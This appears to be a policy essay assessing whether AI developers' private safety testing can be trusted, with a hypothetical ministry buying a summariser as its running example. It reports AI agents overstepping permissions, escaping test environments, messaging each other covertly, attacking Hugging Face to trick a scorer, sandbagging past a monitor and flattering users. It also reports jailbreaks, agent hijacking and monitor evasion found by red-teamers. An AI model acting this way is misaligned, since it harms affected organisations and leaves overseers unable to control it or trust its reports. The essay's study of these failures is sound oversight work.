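A developer's test results cannot show that a model is fit for a military task. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that international law and support for military decisions are not among the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. A developer could accept this and answer that it never claimed to certify its model for military use, and it is reasonable to leave such tests to the buyer, who knows the mission. But so far the buyer has little to test with. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that only about 2% of benchmarks concern defence, and that most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. When the Pentagon looked for a replacement for Anthropic's Claude in 2026, it tested which models 25 of its "power users" preferred, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to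 replace Anthropic* (2026). Their preferences don't show whether a model is accurate, because users can like a model that invents things.

A second reply is that classical methods need a specification, which a general-purpose model lacks. Khlaaf and Myers West would agree, since they argue that nobody can assess "general" safety, so engineers should assess each use. The ministry can write a specification for its summariser even though OpenAI cannot write one for everything Astra might do.

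Even then, the methods are hard to apply. A fault tree yields a failure rate only if the engineer can estimate how often each cause occurs, which is hard for a model whose errors change with small changes in wording. A 2023 presentation to the NDIA, a defence industry association, stated that MIL-STD-882E, the military standard then in force, contained no guidance on machine learning. A year later, another presentation to the NDIA reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A planned revision would add an index of how critical the AI is, to set how rigorously engineers must check the software.

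Others are trying to adapt established safety engineering methods to AI. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for military AI in which each claim about a system needs supporting evidence. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems includes task-by-task certification, which would also suit a model with many uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common risk thresholds that outsiders could audit across companies, but only for cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research.

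Defence testers themselves have supplied a third reply. Khlaaf and Myers West call military test and evaluation "tried-and-true". Two years earlier, an official from the Pentagon's operational test office had admitted that its "tried-and-true" test designs were not enough for AI and that the office had nothing equivalent to replace them. He was speaking to the committee behind the National Academies' study of testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF), *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The department's procedures had worked well on most weapon systems for 70 years, but they relied on a clear line between testing during development and testing in realistic use, and AI systems need retraining and retesting for as long as they are in service.

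The committee judged that industry was more sophisticated. One contractor had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. But the contractors' techniques mostly measured a model's accuracy in isolation and were heavily biased towards computer vision. May Casterline, a committee co-chair who worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Federal News Network that commercial practice could serve as part of a blueprint but did not work in some military settings, such as where a unit cannot easily send its data to a central location.

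In March 2025, before the Pentagon published that year's guidebooks, *Safe and Effective*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended contracts that require suppliers to share information about how they design their systems. It also called for common, validated simulation tools and for guidance that makes principles such as "equitability" measurable. Shanahan said at the launch that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said the services had long experience of testing software that changed every couple of years, but AI updates might arrive within hours or days.

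At the same event, Josh Wallin, the CNAS report's author, described an AI pilot, built for a US defence research agency, that had easily beaten a human in simulated dogfights. When it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the novel manoeuvres that had impressed its developers. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore right that a system needs testing where people will use it, but wrong to suggest that the military already has suitable methods for AI.

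Later evidence weakens two of their other claims. They wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, but Astra's success on OpenAI's private set of new software flaws counts against that. They also dismissed concerns about what models might do on their own as speculative. That is hard to maintain after the attack on Hugging Face, and CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) treats alignment as a national security problem. Their own definition of safety includes preventing harm that comes from a system's intent, so an agent that attacks a network without permission is a safety hazard. OpenAI's honeypot test checks for this behaviour.

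None of these replies addresses the argument about independence, which also applies to a buyer in a hurry. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A three-month trial with twenty analysts would not fit within those 30 days.

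## The case that the public record cannot settle the question

Outsiders know about a developer's private tests mainly from what the developer chooses to publish. A company may publish a short system card because it tests badly or because it guards its methods, and a long card may describe many weak tests. So on the third view, nobody can conclude from these documents that developers test better than published methods allow, or that they fall short of safety engineering.

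In *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026), an article in *Science*, Thorsten Holz, a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, argues that the findings that matter most, including test results for unreleased models, are the hardest for outsiders to check. His example comes from summer 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

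Holz also helped develop ExploitGym, the hacking exercises that OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. The companies run the tests themselves, in coordination with ExploitGym's developers, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so most outsiders could not repeat its result even though the benchmark was public.

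A developer can let investigators in after an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

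### What three developers disclosed about their biology and chemistry tests

The best measurements of disclosure concern tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results.

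A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise. To earn half a point on one criterion, a report must say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and say whether the developer chose them before running the test.

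STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a bad test by describing it honestly. It could also earn no marks for an excellent test if it published nothing about it.

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from that spring. The three researchers, who had all helped write STREAM, chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so the study counted 23 in total.

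| Model | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test | A useful detail the developer gave | A detail it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 | How it had changed a public test of laboratory protocols | What its choice of an easier virology test meant for the result |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 | Human scores on the virology test | An example question from its private bioweapons test |
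| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores on the same test |

Between them, the companies fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. None met the other seven. No company published an example question with its answer or a full account of its elicitation, and none stated which results would have changed its conclusion.

OpenAI's o3 report left out a detail that matters for interpreting its virology test scores. OpenAI used a version of the test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used but had not explained that this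 version might hide a difference between the models. However, SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

The study covers one kind of risk and one kind of test in three reports, which the companies wrote before STREAM existed. It gives good evidence that readers lacked important information in spring 2025, but it cannot show whether the tests were good.

### Scores without a threshold or a human baseline

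Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

Google, for example, said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". It published results from six multiple-choice tests and compared them only with those of other Gemini models. Readers can't tell whether these results support Google's conclusion, because the company didn't say what score a dangerous model would get.

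Expert scores would have been an obvious comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them from published sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the test. Still, if Google's limit was expert performance, its own results counted against its conclusion.

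Google may have believed that multiple-choice questions are much easier than laboratory work, so that a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use to an attacker. That is reasonable, but it would mean the six tests could not rule out the danger. The conclusion would then have to rest on Google's open-ended red-teaming, and AI Lab Watch notes that the company mentioned this work without sharing its results.

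A ministry could face the same gap with its summariser. Suppose the developer reports that 2% of summaries contain an invented fact. The ministry cannot tell whether this is good unless it knows how often its own analysts invent facts, what rate would be too high, and whether the test documents resembled intelligence reports. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

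Elicitation can also change a score greatly. Google first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta got 5% on one set of hacking tests because its elicitation was poor, and other researchers raised the score to 100%. AI Lab Watch concludes from such cases that companies substantially understate what their models can do, but it also calls its examples cherry-picked and acknowledges that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. Its post therefore shows that some tests were poor and that several safety claims lacked support, but it cannot establish how good private testing is overall.

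### Whether reporting has improved since 2025

No one seems to have repeated the STREAM study for 2026 models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that measures how complete evaluation reports are, but leaves tracking the trend to future work. The available evidence is piecemeal, and some of it concerns transparency in general.

The best recent biology reports do seem more detailed than those from 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives an expert baseline for its laboratory questions and a provisional threshold for its coronavirus test, both missing from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, including a helpful-only version, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says it includes all the benchmark scores and a full description of the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another company's model, states that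 testers ran each automated biology benchmark three times, at the highest reasoning effort and with up to 65,536 tokens per call.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% included technical categories, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) announced the results of an annual index of how open AI companies are, and AI Cat News' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the average score fell from 58 to 40. The index also covers matters such as training data, and it included some Chinese companies for the first time, so the fall does not show that test reports got worse.

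Companies differ widely in how much information they share. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses a panel of outside experts, gave Anthropic B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B-, and Mistral D-. The panel still criticised companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. That month, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found that results from weapons-related tests remained hard to compare and recommended setting thresholds in advance.

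Developers disclose especially little about agents. They had published system cards specific to the agent for only four of the 30 leading agents in the AI Agent Index, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A ministry that buys a summarising agent may therefore find a detailed card for the model and nothing about the agent. The leading developers probably disclose more about their biology tests than they did in spring 2025, but there is no good evidence that the wider industry has improved.

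### Why developers keep tests private

One reason is commercial. According to a Reuters report that the Austrian newspaper Krone summarised in *Anthropic gewährt externen Prüfern Zutritt*, Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. But information that a company regards as vital intellectual property may also bear on the model's risks. For example, the prompts and tools used for elicitation may also improve the product.

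The risk of contamination is a second reason, at least for keeping test questions private. Some test material is also hazardous. A question about modifying a virus may teach the reader something about how to do it, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak may help other attackers.

The last reason, legal exposure, has the least evidence. *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, an article on the minor news site AlgeriaTech, claims that copyright lawsuits have made developers vaguer about their training data because "a vague disclosure is easier to defend than a specific one". The same incentive could apply to safety tests. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, and a plaintiff would want to use a test showing that a company knew about a fault. But neither source shows that a developer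 withheld a test result for this reason.

These reasons justify hiding some kinds of information much more than others. The kinds are test items, test design and error rates. Test items are the questions and their answers. The design includes the number of items, the elicitation method, the scoring rule and the threshold. Error rates show how often the model failed, and how often the test missed a failure or reported a false one.

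| Reason for secrecy | Case for hiding test items | Case for hiding the design | Case for hiding error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Strong | Weak | None |
| Hazardous content | Strong for weapons and hacking | Moderate for elicitation, otherwise weak | Moderate for safeguards, otherwise weak |
| Commercial secrets | Moderate | Moderate for elicitation, otherwise weak | Weak |
| Legal exposure | Weak | Weak | Strong for the seller, but no help to the buyer |

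A developer that tests the summariser on 500 private documents can keep every document secret and still publish how many it used, what counts as an unsupported statement, how often two graders agreed, and how many errors they found. It could also publish one example question. Reed and colleagues point out that a single question carries far less risk of contamination than a whole benchmark, and that a developer can black out the dangerous parts. Where even this is too risky, McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show the details to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation in which testers kept both the questions and the model's weights secret.

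Withholding error rates is harder to justify. A precise figure for how often a monitor misses an attack could encourage attackers, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges that detailed reports may expose vulnerabilities. But a developer could give a ministry that figure in confidence. Publishing how often a model makes ordinary errors, such as inventing a cargo, would endanger nobody.

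Recent agreements with outside evaluators make a similar distinction. OpenAI may ask one evaluator, Apollo Research, to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms.

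### What silence and unchecked claims are worth

A ministry that finds no mention of a test in a system card may suspect that the developer never ran it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often developers mention the tests they run. Suppose the ministry initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer tested the summariser for planted instructions. If developers mention 90% of such tests, the omission lowers its estimate to about 9%. If they mention 20%, its estimate falls only to about 44%.

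Nobody knows the true figure, but the STREAM study suggests that it is well below 90% even for harmless details. Google left out expert scores that other researchers could find in published papers, so it is unlikely to have withheld them because they were hazardous or trade secrets. If a report doesn't mention a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the test never took place. The evidence is stronger if the ministry asks about a specific test, offers to keep the answer confidential, and still gets no reply.

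The same reasoning applies to a developer's statement that it tested the model thoroughly. If every careful developer and nine in ten careless ones would say this, the statement raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. Admissions that hurt the seller deserve more weight, because a careless company has less reason to make them. OpenAI's disclosure that its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate underperformance is one example.

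The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the problem. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that got round the model's safeguards in general, after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that outside red-teamers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI may well have been right, but a ministry buying the model that week would have known of a confirmed failure and a fix that the institute had not confirmed. It should have planned as though the safeguards might fail again.

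## What outside checks and the test failures of 2026 show

Some outsiders have tested the same models as the developers, and their results are better evidence about private testing than any system card. They have found serious weaknesses, though often with access the developer gave them. They would have found little new if internal tests caught nearly every fault. In 2026 several tests, including some run by outsiders, also failed in a more basic way, because the models got out of the test environment and into other organisations' systems.

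### METR's assessment of four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared private information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

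METR then wrote a private report for each company, as well as the public report. Each company chose which of its private information METR could publish. The four companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which gave METR more independence than earlier agreements had. A month later, however, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

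METR acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. A company could leave without explanation before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not central, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but it needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models. Its report therefore describes the four developers together and gives little indication of which one tests best.

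METR's evidence came from four of its own benchmarks, two other benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure), and records of real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would have survived a determined effort by the company to shut it down. It expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

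METR had a mixed view of the companies' own evidence. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR also gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, which measure how readily a model misbehaves in staged situations. Developers rely heavily on tests of this general kind, such as Anthropic's automated audit.

Some of the companies' private information was more useful. Each company's best model cannot carry out long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down in its chain of thought, a fact about the models' architecture that METR called crucial. A monitor that reads the chain of thought so has a good chance of catching a plan that needs such reasoning. A black-box tester could not have established this. METR's work supports the developers' claim to better access more than a claim to better tests. The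 finding about monitors may soon be out of date, since OpenAI later reported that its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate underperformance.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks that with this access they would have caught the researcher almost at once, and that it would be very hard for a current model to get past the monitors as the researcher did.

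METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. Anthropic had reasoned that the model could not easily do the jobs of its own entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If 16 people chosen at random all agree, as many as 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Even with access to its own model, Anthropic did not have a test that could settle the question. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public risk report as the updated version anticipated.

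### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. Both worked through the public API, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Anthropic had to leave out the tests that require reading a model's private reasoning.

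In Anthropic's largest test, a Claude model examined each model by playing the user and inventing the surrounding situation, starting from 250 prompts. Anthropic based its scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

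OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting the operator's instructions ahead of a user's, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On difficult factual questions, without tools such as web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers. The ministry may prefer a summariser that leaves gaps to one that fills them with invented details.

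None of this testing required access to the other company's weights, so outsiders could have run many of the tests if the developers had published them. Bowman and colleagues reported that Anthropic was releasing some of the materials.

The exchange also exposed flaws in the tests. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its test software for Claude. The Claude models were much better at completing a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, but Anthropic attributed most of the gap to shortcomings in its own software. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. For another test, OpenAI's red-teamers had written conversations that exposed weaknesses in particular models. The company replayed these conversations to Claude,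 so the test could miss a weakness that only Claude has. If a ministry compares a score from OpenAI's internal tests with one from Anthropic's, part of the difference may come from the tests rather than the models.

The exchange is weaker evidence on whether each company had missed faults in its own models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on, although some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, covered less familiar areas. If so, OpenAI's internal testing had already found most of what a capable rival could find from outside. But this is OpenAI's judgement, and Anthropic didn't have the time or access for a full search.

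### Weaknesses that government testers found

In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI studied an early version and later attacked the released one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

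OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had an advantage in this case because its team knew both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and could see how a flaw of one kind might help an attack of the other kind. A ministry has reason to want the same mix of skills, because an agent that can open files in the ministry's archive is exposed to both kinds of attack.

The UK AI Security Institute relied more on access. In May 2025 it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies and the chains of thought of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack the others separately. The work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about product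 settings that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Meanwhile, OpenAI's other internal and external tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

OpenAI notes that some of the failures would have been much harder for a malicious user to find without this access. The institute's results therefore support the claims that OpenAI's own testers had missed faults and that access like the institute's makes testing much more effective. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent before its launch. Sixteen researchers in OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers made 110 attack attempts, of which 16 exceeded the company's risk thresholds.

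CAISI and the UK institute had similar success with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They could see the system's scores as they attacked it, and they had Anthropic's notes on known vulnerabilities. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general weakness that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of patching it, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described the weaknesses in both companies' models as previously undiscovered. But some of them were in prototypes that Anthropic had shared so that testers could find such problems before release, which makes them weaker evidence against internal testing than faults in a finished product would be.

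Anthropic's safeguards later improved. In January 2026 they withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers still found narrower ones (CNAS, 2026). If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the chance that any one attempt produces a universal jailbreak would be below about 1 in 66,000, with 95% confidence. But attackers change their methods, and failed attempts with older methods are a poor guide to how well a safeguard will resist new ones. The UK institute developed a new method the next month.

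Even a narrow jailbreak can have large consequences for customers. In June 2026 the US government responded to one by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Anthropic, which described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and "non-universal", had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. A ministry outside the United States could therefore lose its summariser overnight, even if the jailbreak had nothing to do with summaries.

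None of these cases shows the recall of internal testing, which is the share of real faults that it catches. Outsiders report faults that the developer missed, but many of the faults that the developer caught and fixed stay private. A developer could estimate recall by checking how many of an outside team's findings were already on its private list. Suppose an outside team finds 15 faults in the summariser, and 12 of them are on that list. If the two teams searched independently, the developer's recall is about 12 in 15, or 80%. If only three were on the list, it is about 20%. The developer could publish this estimate without describing any faults. The estimate will be too high if both teams tend to find the same easy faults. Testing with planted faults measures recall more directly.

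### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users sometimes find a fault that every internal check has let through. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

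OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and happy users, and it released the update. After watching how people used it for two days, the company saw that the model was misbehaving, and it began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not added that work to its launch tests.

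Better access would not have prevented this. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and a huge number of users, but its launch tests did not cover this risk, and it overruled the people who had noticed something. Its A/B test had the same weakness as the Pentagon's poll of 25 power users, since people may prefer a model because of its fault. A sycophantic summariser might emphasise whatever supports a theory the analyst mentions in the prompt, and the analyst might rate the summary highly as a result. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping one.

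### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) add details about the company's response.

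| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw this, and saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Used the message board to help them move through the network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
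| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded the internal service, then restored the message board after its removal | OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | Carried out the main attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test |
| 16 to 17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
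| 19 to 20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to link its agents to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's investigation began 68 days after the first message and 22 days after the June alert. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face's staff had already stopped the activity on their own servers when the two companies discussed it. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

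Several parts of the test setup had failed. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach an internal service that did. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had given agents a lot of computing power for tasks that might have been impossible. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. The people in charge of the response in early July did not know what another team had seen in May.

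OpenAI later searched the research model's training records with an improved monitor. It found that agents had increasingly probed their test infrastructure and communicated without permission during one training run, and that training had sometimes rewarded the probing. OpenAI therefore already had the evidence before the attack. However, it improved the monitor with the incident in mind, so finding this misbehaviour in old records does not show that the monitor would have caught a new kind.

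OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, mostly from the last week of that period. The investigators counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

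Forlini reports that the investigators found the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and added that its own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained an answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

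That detail also reveals a fault in the measurement, because a scorer that checks only the answer gives a cheating agent the same credit as one that solved the task. OpenAI was trying to find out how well its models could hack. Without a separate check on how they got their answers, it could have recorded a false result, even though the agents had shown considerable hacking ability in another way.

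Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so readers can't tell how clearly the company told them what was off limits. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce such behaviour.

### Incidents at other developers and outside testers

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It planned to work with METR on an independent review. Meta made a similar admission, and both companies said the hacking happened in tests before release, according to Axios.

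Outside testers had the same problem, so these failures don't show that developers are careless or that outsiders should do the testing. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for OpenAI and other developers, was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and the fictional target in one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

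Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July and paused the tests. OpenAI's account gives no date for the attack, so the length of the delay is unclear. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same test environment. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several companies. A ministry that sees similar incidents at two developers should ask whether the same contractor ran both tests.

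The UK AI Security Institute had a similar failure in a test that began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The institute had deliberately given the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models.

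In both of its unsanctioned actions, Sol used real outside services that it did not need for the task. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August. Readers would need to know how many runs each model had before using the split between the two developers to judge whose models are safer.

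The institute noticed its problem much sooner than OpenAI did, but the comparison is rough because the institute was watching a single test shortly after a widely publicised attack, while OpenAI's agents had spread their activity over two months of training and testing. Neither had contained its agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and cited researchers who think that better security controls alone will not solve the problem.

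Containing a model and detecting its faults are separate skills. Just as a laboratory can identify a virus correctly and still let it escape, developers whose models broke into real systems may have good tests for invented facts or dangerous knowledge. Most of the 2026 incidents are therefore stronger evidence about containment across the field, including at the institutions that would check the developers' work, than about the quality of private test methods.

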